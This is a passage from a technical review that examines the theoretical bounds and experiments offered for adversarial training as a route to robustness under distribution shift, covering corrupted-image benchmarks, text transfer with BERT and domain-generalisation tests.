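$$(M+1)\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d_0)^{2\kappa^2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}.$$

The proof needs one extra step. If the root-mean-square move is at most $r$, at most a fraction $\kappa^2$ of images can move further than $r/\kappa$, and the loss on each of those can rise by at most $M$. The remaining images move by at most $r/\kappa$, so the covering argument applies to them. Yi and colleagues use the looser fraction $\kappa$, which gives the extra $M\kappa$ term.

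With $\kappa=0.1$, the model has to withstand perturbations twenty times as large as the shift the theorem covers. The $\ell_2$ training radius in the CIFAR-10 experiments was 1/6, which would cover a root-mean-square shift of only 1/120. The exponent is then 884,737, so this version of the bound is vacuous too. $\kappa$ also can't be made very small, because the radius $2r/\kappa$ would eventually span the whole data set and the model would have to behave almost identically on every input.

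### From training loss to a guarantee

Theorems 1 and 2 apply to input-robust models, and Theorem 3 is meant to show that AT produces them. Its algorithm is PGD training on one random image at a time, with $K$ inner steps that follow the gradient itself instead of its sign. Let $\tilde R(\theta)$ be the AT objective on the training sample. Under the assumptions discussed below,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R(\theta_{T+1})]-\min_\theta\tilde R(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{G^2\Lambda}{\mu^2T},$$

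where $G$ limits the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, $\Lambda$ limits how fast the gradient of $\tilde R$ changes, and $\mu$ comes from the assumption about stationary points. Doubling the number of training steps halves the bound on the remaining gap. The number $K$ of inner steps has to grow only with the logarithm of $T$. A second version of the theorem holds with high probability, but its bound is more than 50 times as large.

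A low AT objective implies input robustness. If $\tilde R(\theta)\le\kappa_1$, the clean training loss is also at most $\kappa_1$, because the adversary's perturbation can be zero. Perturbations can raise the average loss by at most $\kappa_1$, and they can lower it by at most $\kappa_1$ because the loss is never negative. The model is therefore input-robust with tolerance $2\kappa_1$.

Corollary 1 puts the pieces together. If some model in the class achieves an AT objective of at most $\kappa_0$ at radius $2r$, then with high probability the trained model satisfies

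$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}R_Q(\theta_{T+1})\ \le\ 3\kappa_0+\tilde O\!\left(\frac1T\right)+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d_0)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(2/\eta)}{n}}.$$

$\tilde O(1/T)$ stands for a constant divided by $T$, up to logarithmic factors. One of the three $\kappa_0$ terms comes from the clean training loss, and the other two come from the tolerance.

The left side is the full worst-case risk, without the risk of the best model in the class subtracted, although Yi and colleagues call it the excess risk. The term $3\kappa_0$ does not shrink with $n$ or $T$, so the stated rate requires $\kappa_0$ to be close to zero. The preprint also prints $2d_0^{(\cdots)}$ where Theorem 1 has $(2d_0)^{(\cdots)}$. For the $W_2$ case, it gives the ball a radius of $r/\kappa_0$, but Theorem 2 supports only a radius on the order of $r$.

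### Testing the assumptions

**Bounded loss.** Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit because it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. Counting errors gives a loss with an upper limit of $M=1$, but that loss jumps at the decision boundary and has no useful gradient. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that practitioners therefore attack and train with a smooth substitute, and that attacks on it tend to overestimate robustness. Boundedness is the mildest of the assumptions, since one could cap the loss smoothly at a chosen $M$.

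**Every stationary point is a global minimum.** Theorem 3 assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\tilde R(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\big(\tilde R(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}\tilde R(\theta')\big).$$

The inequality requires the objective to be at its minimum wherever the gradient is zero. Yi and colleagues cite observations and proofs for networks with far more parameters than training examples, but those results concern ordinary training. The inequality does not hold for all weights. If every weight is zero in a network with a hidden layer of rectified linear units, and the data set has ten equally common classes, the model gives each class a probability of 10% for every image. The gradient is then zero, but the loss is far from its minimum. The inequality may still hold in the region that training visits.

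Theorem 3 also assumes that, around each training image and for any weights, the loss is **strongly concave in the perturbation**. This means the loss curves downwards as the perturbation varies, so the inner search has only one peak to find. The assumption is false for common networks at every perturbation radius, although Yi and colleagues consider it reasonable for small perturbations. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's raw outputs. In a network of rectified linear units, those outputs are linear functions of the image as long as the same units stay active. The loss around almost any image is therefore convex in the perturbation, so it curves upwards or not at all. ResNet-34, which Yi and colleagues use in their image experiments, is a network of this kind.

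Strong concavity also conflicts with a small $\kappa_0$. Let $m$ be the assumed downward curvature. Adding the concavity inequalities for $\delta$ and $-\delta$ gives

$$L(\theta;x+\delta,y)+L(\theta;x-\delta,y)\ \le\ 2L(\theta;x,y)-m\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The left side can't be negative, so the clean loss is at least $m\|\delta\|_2^2/2$ for every allowed $\delta$. The training loss can therefore approach zero only if $m$ does too. But $\Lambda$ contains a term proportional to $1/m$, so the convergence bound grows as $3\kappa_0$ shrinks.

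The training runs also departed from the theorem's assumptions. They used momentum and a learning rate that dropped in steps, and the $\ell_\infty$ runs followed the sign of the gradient. Theorem 3 therefore does little to explain why those runs succeeded or failed.

**Near-zero adversarial training loss** is the easiest assumption to check, and large networks can come close to meeting it. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* cites earlier work in which a model reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images. The model's accuracy on attacked test images was much lower, and researchers now study this gap in its own right.

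### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a network's error under attack throughout AT at radius 8/255. The error on attacked test images was 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut and rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and contrast it with ordinary deep learning, where long training usually does little harm to test performance.

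Later work has reduced this problem but not removed it. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 passes through the data. Its accuracy under attack peaked at 52.91% and ended at 45.16%. With their method, which also gives extra weight to training examples with a high loss, accuracy under attack peaked at 51.95% and ended at 48.58%, but clean accuracy was about 1.5 points lower than with PGD. On CIFAR-100, their method's accuracy under attack still fell almost six points from its peak by the end of training.

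The loss of robustness is mostly invisible on clean images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), 10.21% of test images were robustly classified at the best point of PGD training but not at the end. The figure for TRADES was 7.32%. The final models still classified these images correctly without an attack, so the decision boundary had moved closer to the images without crossing them.

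Corollary 1's bound is vacuous, so robust overfitting doesn't contradict it. But the overfitting does show that the sampling term reflects a real gap between training and test error, not only looseness in the proof. The corollary covers half the training radius, so the relevant test for a model trained at 8/255 is an attack at 4/255. Liu and colleagues report that their PGD-trained network misclassified 34.8% of test images at that radius under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. If such a model's training loss were near zero, the sampling term would have to account for almost all of that error.

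The evidence applies less directly to Yi and colleagues' models, which they trained with a radius of 2/255. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds much milder robust overfitting at 2/255.

### A bound for one method is not a comparison

Even a tight version of Corollary 1 wouldn't show that adversarial training (AT) does better than ERM. Suppose it guaranteed that an adversarially trained model errs on at most 30% of any shifted data set in the ball. An ERM model might still err on only 10% of the data set someone actually has, even if no theorem guarantees it. Showing that AT is better would require a lower bound on the risk of ERM, which Yi and colleagues don't give. A smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller risk, yet they infer from the smaller bound for a more input-robust model that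 it will perform better on shifted data.

The paper's discussion further weakens the contrast between AT and ERM. It cites results showing that ordinary gradient training, continued long enough, can also find the most input-robust model under some conditions, and it recommends AT because AT finds that model much faster. Theorem 1 would apply equally well to such an ERM model. Whether AT beats ERM on shifted data therefore has to be tested experimentally. In the paper's experiments on corrupted images, AT did better on average.

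In Remark 3, Yi and colleagues say they exclude large shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons, because the bounds become vacuous when $r$ is large. The sampling term falls as $r$ grows, but $\kappa$ rises, because few useful models keep their loss steady under perturbations large enough to change a photograph into a cartoon. At the small radii where $\kappa$ can be low, the number of cells still makes the bound vacuous.

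### The theorems on pre-training

Many models learn first from a large general data set and then continue on a smaller one for the task at hand, which practitioners call pre-training and fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues argue that adversarial pre-training gives a better starting point. Let $Q_0$ be the pre-training distribution and $P_0$ the distribution for the later task. Theorem 4 states that if the pre-trained model's worst-case risk over a $W_\infty$ ball around $Q_0$ is at most $\kappa_{\text{pre}}$, then over the ball of the same radius around $P_0$ it is at most

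$$\kappa_{\text{pre}}+2M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0).$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is half the integral of $|dP_0-dQ_0|$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The proof applies the same worst-case perturbation to both distributions and bounds the difference in average loss.

If two collections of 100 images share 90, the total variation distance between them is 0.1 and the bound rises by $0.2M$. If they share none, the distance is 1 and the bound is $\kappa_{\text{pre}}+2M$, which is vacuous because the loss lies between 0 and $M$. A sharper proof would use that range to remove the factor 2, but $\kappa_{\text{pre}}+M$ would be vacuous as well. Total variation also ignores how similar the images are, so slightly changing one pixel in every image can produce a collection at distance 1 from the original.

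This is close to the situation in the paper's own experiment, which used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, for pre-training and enlarged CIFAR-10 images for fine-tuning. Enlarging a 32 × 32 picture blurs it in a way that few ImageNet photographs are blurred, so the two distributions barely overlap. The classes also differ, so fine-tuning needs a new final layer, whereas Theorem 4 applies the same loss function to both distributions.

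Theorem 5, the $W_2$ version, needs low risk over a ball around $Q_0$ of radius

$$\sqrt{2D^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0)+r_2^2},$$

where $r_2$ is the radius wanted around $P_0$. When the distributions don't overlap, this is at least $\sqrt2\,D$. No two inputs are further apart than $D$, so the ball contains every distribution of inputs, and the pre-trained model would need a low loss on every possible image.

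Both theorems describe the model before fine-tuning and don't guarantee that its robustness survives it. But because the pre-trained model is fixed before anyone draws the new data, its adversarial loss on a sample from the new task exceeds the true value by at most $M\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)/(2n)}$ with high probability. For 50,000 images and $\eta=0.05$, that is only $0.0055M$.

### Later bounds and what they assume

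Other bounds, besides that of Yi and colleagues, also depend on input dimension. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, objected that existing guarantees for general losses were either far too conservative in high dimensions or valid only for very large samples. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that bounds on robust generalisation must depend on the dimension unless one assumes additional structure.

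One approach uses a Wasserstein ball around the sample large enough to contain the true distribution. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a worst-case bound of this kind, but the necessary radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the sample size and $d_0$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, halving the radius would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) proves a related bound for Wasserstein-robust training, with an extra loss proportional to a margin $\epsilon$. This bound fails with probability at most $Ke^{-Kn\epsilon^{d_0}}$, where $K$ is a constant. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $d_0=3{,}072$, $\epsilon^{d_0}$ is about $10^{-925}$, so no feasible $n$ lowers that limit appreciably. The same paper cites later work by Gao whose estimate does not depend on the dimension but requires a Lipschitz framework (one that limits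 how fast the loss can change with the input) and distributions with light tails.

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Kim and Kwon bound the generalisation error of AT by the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution, so that the relevant dimension is that of the distribution itself. Liu and colleagues cite estimates of about 26 for CIFAR-10. Their theorem combines a Wasserstein ball with a second allowance, $\gamma$, for sampling error, which they measure by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With high probability, the attacked risk on the true distribution is at most the training loss over this larger set. They assume neither a bounded loss nor a limit on how fast it changes. However, the guarantee requires

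$$\gamma>\frac{m\log(4/\delta)}{n},$$

where $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ that it takes to cover the data, and $\delta$ depends on how much larger the training radius is than the test radius.

As a rough check, we can treat CIFAR-10 images as a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and take $\delta=4/255$. Covering the cube then takes about $32^{26}\approx10^{39}$ balls. For the guarantee to apply with 50,000 images, $\gamma$ would have to exceed $10^{35}$, but the experiments used 0.1. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the trained networks, even though using the intrinsic dimension shortens the number of balls from thousands of digits to about forty. The same count would also make Theorem 1 of Yi and colleagues vacuous.

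Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, avoid covering the input space and bring back a dependence on the model class. They consider several training domains and one unseen target. Their bound on the attacked risk in the target domain is the sum of:

- the average attacked risk on the training samples;
- a weighted average of the discrepancies between the training domains;
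- the discrepancy between the target and the closest mixture of training domains;
- terms for the capacity of the model class, and terms for sampling error.

The discrepancy between two domains is the largest difference in attacked risk between them for any model in the class. With three training domains of 2,000 images each, a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the sampling terms add up to about 0.25, a quarter of the maximum loss.

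The other terms are harder to control. The capacity terms shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ but grow with the size of the weights. For a flexible class of networks, the discrepancy between photographs and sketches could be close to its maximum, because some network in the class is probably right on nearly all the photographs and wrong on nearly all the sketches. Computing the discrepancy with the target requires data from the target. In a toy problem with two Gaussian classes, Zou and Liu prove that robustness on the target worsens as the target is rotated further from the training domains. They also bound the average attacked risk over randomly drawn domains, at a rate that depends on the number of training domains.

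*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) bounds a different quantity for finite samples, the excess of the adversarial risk.

The risk of an already trained model is simpler to bound. By the $W_\infty$ identity, the worst-case risk over the ball equals the attacked risk under $P$, which we can estimate from held-out data without any covering. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has 34.8% error under attack at radius 4/255. With 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value) adds 1.2 points at 95% confidence. If the attack found every perturbation that causes an error, the network's error rate is at most about 36% on any distribution within $W_\infty$ distance 4/255 of $P$.

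*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) extends this reasoning to shifts where only the average distance that examples move is limited. If that average is at most $\bar d$ and the adversary's radius is $R$, the risk on the shifted data is at most the attacked risk plus $\bar d/R$, because at most that fraction of examples can move further than $R$. For an average move of 0.4/255, the bound for the same network is about 46%, compared with an error of 15.2% on clean test images. The true bound could be higher because AutoAttack may miss some perturbations, and calculating it requires knowing $\bar d$ in advance.

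## Accuracy on corrupted images and on text from new sources

Corrupted photographs should fit the theory better than sketches or scans from another hospital, because noise and blur alter an image without changing its label or the mix of classes. The standard test collections, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply fifteen artificial corruptions at five levels of severity to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Yi and colleagues used both collections to support their bound and ran a similar test on text.

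### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10-C

They trained a ResNet-34 on clean CIFAR-10 images in three ways: by ERM, by AT with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1/6 (for pixel values between 0 and 1), and by AT with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. The adversary took eight steps. These are the results at the strongest severity:

| Test images | ERM | AT, $\ell_2$ | AT, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.82% | 94.93% | 93.48% |
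| Gaussian noise | 34.75% | 70.39% | 80.18% |
| Pixelation | 42.89% | 79.78% | 85.98% |
| Glass blur | 48.95% | 71.34% | 77.10% |
| Brightness | 90.69% | 89.37% | 88.15% |
| Fog | 67.03% | 51.08% | 41.00% |
| Contrast | 36.83% | 19.49% | 16.10% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 57.75% | 71.00% | 73.78% |

AT raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 13 to 16 points, a large gain, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. But it did worse than ERM on fog, contrast and brightness. On low-contrast images, the $\ell_\infty$ model's accuracy was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The pattern was similar at lighter severities, with smaller differences.

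How one averages matters too. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested an adversarially trained network on a slightly different set of fifteen corruptions, at all severities. Its average accuracy was 81%, compared with 77% for ERM. They also computed the mean corruption error, which divides the model's error on each corruption by the baseline's and then averages the ratios:

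$$\text{mCE}=\frac1{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\frac{E_k(\text{model})}{E_k(\text{ERM})}.$$

By this measure AT scored 108, where ERM scores 100 and lower is better. AT reduced the network's error on speckle noise from 29.6% to 18.2%, but raised it on brightened images from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of about 2.6. Because the measure uses ratios, easy corruptions such as brightening have more influence on the score. AT also lowered this network's accuracy on clean images by nine points. The same calculation for Yi and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ model at the strongest severity gives about 68, so their improvement holds on either measure.

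### Corruptions lie far outside the training radius

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) measured how far each corruption moves a CIFAR-10 image. At the strongest severity, the average $\ell_2$ distance between an image and its corrupted copy ranged from 2.38 for JPEG compression to 12.95 for brightness. These distances are 14 to 78 times the $\ell_2$ radius that Yi and colleagues trained with. Pairing the corrupted images with different originals is unlikely to shorten them much, so the corrupted test sets almost certainly lie outside the ball that the theorem covers. The theorem would therefore not explain the gains even if its bound were tight.

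For noise there is a simpler explanation, which follows from how little of the movement points towards the decision boundary. Take a linear classifier and an image at distance $m$ from its boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, but it shifts the image towards or away from the boundary by only about $\sigma$. The probability of an error is

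$$\Pr(\text{error})=\Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average length of 5.34, and with $d=3{,}072$ this makes $\sigma$ about 0.096. If training moves the boundary from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of an error falls from 15% to 2%. A worst-case perturbation of length 0.1 can thus be about as harmful as random noise fifty times as long. Deep networks are not linear, but Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism is at work in them, drawing on earlier research on Gaussian noise. Fog and low contrast are not random in this way, so the argument doesn't carry over to them.

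### Why noise gets easier and fog gets harder

Yin and colleagues explain the uneven pattern in terms of spatial frequency. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail and texture. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share at high frequencies than a natural image does. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

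To see which frequencies a model depends on, one experiment added single waves, each with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate. The ERM network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. AT and training with Gaussian noise both made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. In a second test, with random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ERM network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

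This suggests that AT teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. Keeping fine detail can help. On ImageNet, a network that received images without their lowest frequencies classified 64.6% of foggy images correctly, compared with 57.2% for an ordinary network. *Useful nonrobust features*, a study of medical images, makes the more general point that a feature may survive other kinds of shift even if a small adversarial perturbation can destroy it.

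Yin and colleagues found a limit to their explanation. They trained a network on images with random noise whose frequencies matched those of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on foggy images. At the strongest fog severity, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for ERM. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much information, but can't ignore low frequencies because they hold most of the information in a photograph. So frequency predicts quite well which corruptions AT will help with, but it doesn't show how to make networks robust to the others.

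Yi and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy on fog, brightness and contrast differently. They suggest that these corruptions shrink the pixel values, which makes a perturbation of fixed size relatively larger, and they recommend training with a smaller perturbation radius. A smaller radius does reduce the loss, but no radius eliminated it in Kireev and colleagues' experiments.

### Why small radii work best

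Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of radii and averaged its accuracy over all five severities:

| $\ell_2$ training radius | 0 (ERM) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
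| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

The best radius overall was 0.1, although 0.5 is a common choice in research on attacks. The $\ell_\infty$ results show the same pattern. Average accuracy was 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 but 73.8% at the usual 8/255, slightly below ERM.

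A larger radius moves the decision boundary further from the training images, which helps against noise. But it also lowers accuracy on clean images, and a network that misclassifies a clean image will rarely classify the corrupted copy correctly. Most of the benefit comes at small radii, while the loss of clean accuracy keeps growing with the radius. For brightness changes, which ERM already handles well, there is little to gain, so a larger radius mostly lowers accuracy. Accuracy on impulse noise, which ERM handles badly, benefits from a radius five times the overall optimum.

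This explains much of an earlier disagreement. Several papers had concluded that AT doesn't help with corruptions, but according to Kireev and colleagues, those papers used publicly available robust models without adjusting the radius. One of them, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), found that ordinary $\ell_\infty$ AT could strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, most of all on fog and contrast.

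A real user has to choose the radius without knowing which corruptions will occur. Kireev and colleagues chose theirs using the test corruptions. When they repeated the choice on four other corruptions, they got the same radii for CIFAR-10. Those four came from the same broad families as the test corruptions, so this doesn't show that the radii would suit an unrelated shift.

### What plain noise and augmentation achieve

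ERM on clean images is a weak baseline for AT on this test. Kireev and colleagues also compared AT with adding random Gaussian noise to training images, which takes less computation because it needs no search for a worst case. They also tested AugMix, which blends several random transformations of each training image, and added a loss term that keeps the network's predictions consistent across the blends. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

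| Training | CIFAR-10-C, all severities | CIFAR-10-C, strongest severity | ImageNet-100-C, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| AT, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.7% | 71.2% | 47.7% |
| AT, $\ell_2$ | 83.4% | 71.8% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% | 75.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6% | 82.1% | 59.3% |

The figures for ERM and $\ell_\infty$ AT at the strongest severity closely match those of Yi and colleagues, so the gain on CIFAR-10-C looks reliable. But training with plain noise did better than AT, and AugMix did better still.

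The comparison with Gaussian noise training is not quite fair, because three of the fifteen test corruptions are kinds of noise. Average accuracy on the other twelve is about 80% for ERM, 83.8% for $\ell_2$ AT and 83.9% for Gaussian noise training. So AT and noise training do about equally well on corruptions that neither trained on. About two thirds of AT's total gain over ERM comes from the three noise corruptions.

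When every training image had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the network did best on images with about that much noise and had a higher loss on images with less. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was only 80.5%. Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixed this. Adversarial training didn't have the problem because its objective covers the whole ball of perturbations. Gaussian noise in many dimensions nearly always has the same length, so training on it alone doesn't cover smaller perturbations.

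AT can still improve accuracy when combined with a good augmentation. Kireev and colleagues developed a variant that perturbs the network's internal features as well as the image's pixels. Adding it to AugMix with the consistency term raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100-C. Yin and colleagues had earlier tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing the brightness and contrast transformations that overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. It still reached 86% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83% for Gaussian noise and 81% for AT.

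### The ImageNet-C result and its baseline

Yi and colleagues report a much larger effect on full ImageNet. Their ERM model's accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities, was 14.97%. AT raised this to 36.26% with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 and to 33.38% with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. Accuracy rose on every corruption, including fog (from 6.21% to 36.52% with $\ell_2$) and contrast (from 4.31% to 31.73%).

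Yi and colleagues' ResNet-34 baseline has suspiciously low accuracy on corrupted images. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 74.0%, close to the 76.2% of Yin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, which averaged 50.9% on twelve of the fifteen corruptions. Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions directly instead of using the standard compressed files, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but that can hardly account for a 36-point gap. On brightened images alone, the ResNet-50 scored 69.8% and the ResNet-34 33.7%. Even AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, reached 22.2% on ImageNet-C in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*.

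In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) compared twenty adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones and found that accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant share of accuracy on clean ImageNet. In Yi and colleagues' results, that share is 49% for both AT models but 20% for ERM. If the ERM model had also kept 49% of its clean accuracy, it would have scored about 36.4% on ImageNet-C, and AT would have had no advantage. Together with the gain of less than one point on ImageNet-100-C, this makes it likely that most of the reported improvement reflects an unusually poor baseline.

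Later models have also surpassed these figures. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that current vision models average close to 60% or more on ImageNet-C, and argues that the collection may no longer be hard enough. It introduces harder distortions, on which the same models do much worse and differ more from one another. Researchers who want robustness to corruptions don't necessarily use AT now. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), which trains networks with labels for the parts of objects, used models without AT for its tests on corrupted images because AT could have adverse effects there. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, still describe the loss of clean accuracy, which limits the useful radius, as one of the two main obstacles to using AT in practice.

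### Text from new sources

Words can't change by a small amount, so AT needs a different kind of perturbation for text. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the adversary can alter those numbers slightly. Yi and colleagues did this while fine-tuning the base version of BERT, an early pre-trained language model. The adversary took three steps, with a radius of 1.0 in the $\ell_2$ norm or 0.001 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

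Models were trained on text from one source and tested on text from another, in three tasks. The first was to decide whether a film review is positive, using short reviews by experts (SST-2) and long ones by the public (IMDb). The second was to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), with telephone conversations as the training text. The third was to rate how similar two sentences are (STS-B), using pairs from news text (MSRpar and Headlines) or captions (MSRvid and Images). Scores are percentages of correct answers for the first two tasks and correlations with the reference ratings, multiplied by 100, for the third.

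| Training source → test source | ERM | AT, $\ell_2$ | AT, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| Telephone → letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| Telephone → face-to-face | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 62.07 | 64.48 | 67.67 |
| MSRpar → Headlines | 75.58 | 75.27 | 76.12 |
| Images → MSRvid | 89.52 | 90.61 | 90.09 |
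| MSRvid → Images | 84.12 | 83.63 | 83.11 |

AT improved six of the eight scores on new sources with the $\ell_2$ norm and seven with the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Most gains were between one and two points. The results table has no error bars, so the smaller differences could be chance, and the consistency across tasks is stronger evidence than any single score.

Yi and colleagues also cite the narrower gap between scores on the training source and the new source as evidence for AT. They use the gap to separate better transfer from a general gain in accuracy, since AT can also improve a language model's accuracy on familiar text. But the gap also shrinks when the score on the training source falls. After training on MSRvid, the ERM model scored 98.55 on MSRvid and 84.12 on Images, a gap of 14.43. The $\ell_\infty$ model scored lower on both, at 96.65 and 83.11, but had a smaller gap of 13.54.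 With training on Images and testing on MSRvid, the gap shrank by 2.56 points, of which 1.99 came from a lower score on Images and only 0.57 from a higher score on MSRvid. Someone choosing a model for the new source should compare scores on that source rather than gaps.

This objection is weak for the reviews and the telephone conversations. The model trained on SST-2 had an accuracy of 93.57% on SST-2 with both ERM and $\ell_2$ AT, so its gain of 1.44 points on IMDb was an improvement in transfer. After AT, the model trained on telephone conversations was slightly more accurate on letters than on telephone conversations.

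A more plausible explanation for these gains than the Wasserstein argument is that AT acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps the model from fitting accidental details of its training text. The Wasserstein argument probably doesn't apply here, because the IMDb reviews lie far outside any ball of size 0.001 around SST-2. Replacing one word with another almost certainly changes some number in its embedding by more than that, and a long review by a member of the public has few of the same words in the same positions as a short review by a critic.

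Ordinary pre-training may provide some of the same stability. Yi and colleagues perturbed the embeddings in three models of identical structure and measured how much the last layer's output changed. It changed most in a randomly initialised model, less in BERT, and least in RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on more text and for more steps than BERT. This order fits their theory, because RoBERTa also transfers better to new text than BERT does. But three models are too few to separate the effect of stability from that of everything else that more pre-training improves. Current language models are far larger than BERT and have had far more pre-training, so adversarial training may add less to them.

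## Accuracy on domains never seen in training

Yi and colleagues' bounds don't cover shifts as large as the one from photographs to cartoons, so we need experiments to find out whether AT helps with them. Two studies from 2022 compared plain AT with ERM on unseen domains. AT lowered accuracy on all four datasets in one study and made almost no difference on average in the other.

### The benchmarks and the choice of settings

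Both studies used DomainBed, a collection of datasets and testing rules that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020 so that researchers could compare methods under the same conditions. Four of its datasets matter here:

| Dataset | Domains | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 65 |
| VLCS | four older collections of photographs | 5 |
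| TerraIncognita | locations of camera traps | 10 |

Researchers usually leave out each domain in turn as the target and average the results. An average can hide one very weak domain, so *DGSAM* (2025) also reports how much accuracy varies between targets. Most networks in these tests are pre-trained on ImageNet, so some target domains are less new to them than others. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) points out that the photographs in PACS resemble ImageNet so closely that the choice of training method hardly affects accuracy on them.

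NICO, which isn't part of DomainBed, groups photographs of objects by context, such as grass or snow, so the domains differ mainly in background. Camelyon17, from WILDS, is a set of tissue images from five hospitals, and the model has to predict whether an image contains a tumour.

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, and there are at least three ways to choose them in domain generalisation:

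- **Training-domain validation** holds back a fifth of each training domain and keeps the settings that do best on it.
- **Target-domain validation** uses held-back data from the target itself.
- **Out-of-distribution validation** uses a further domain that is neither a training domain nor the target.

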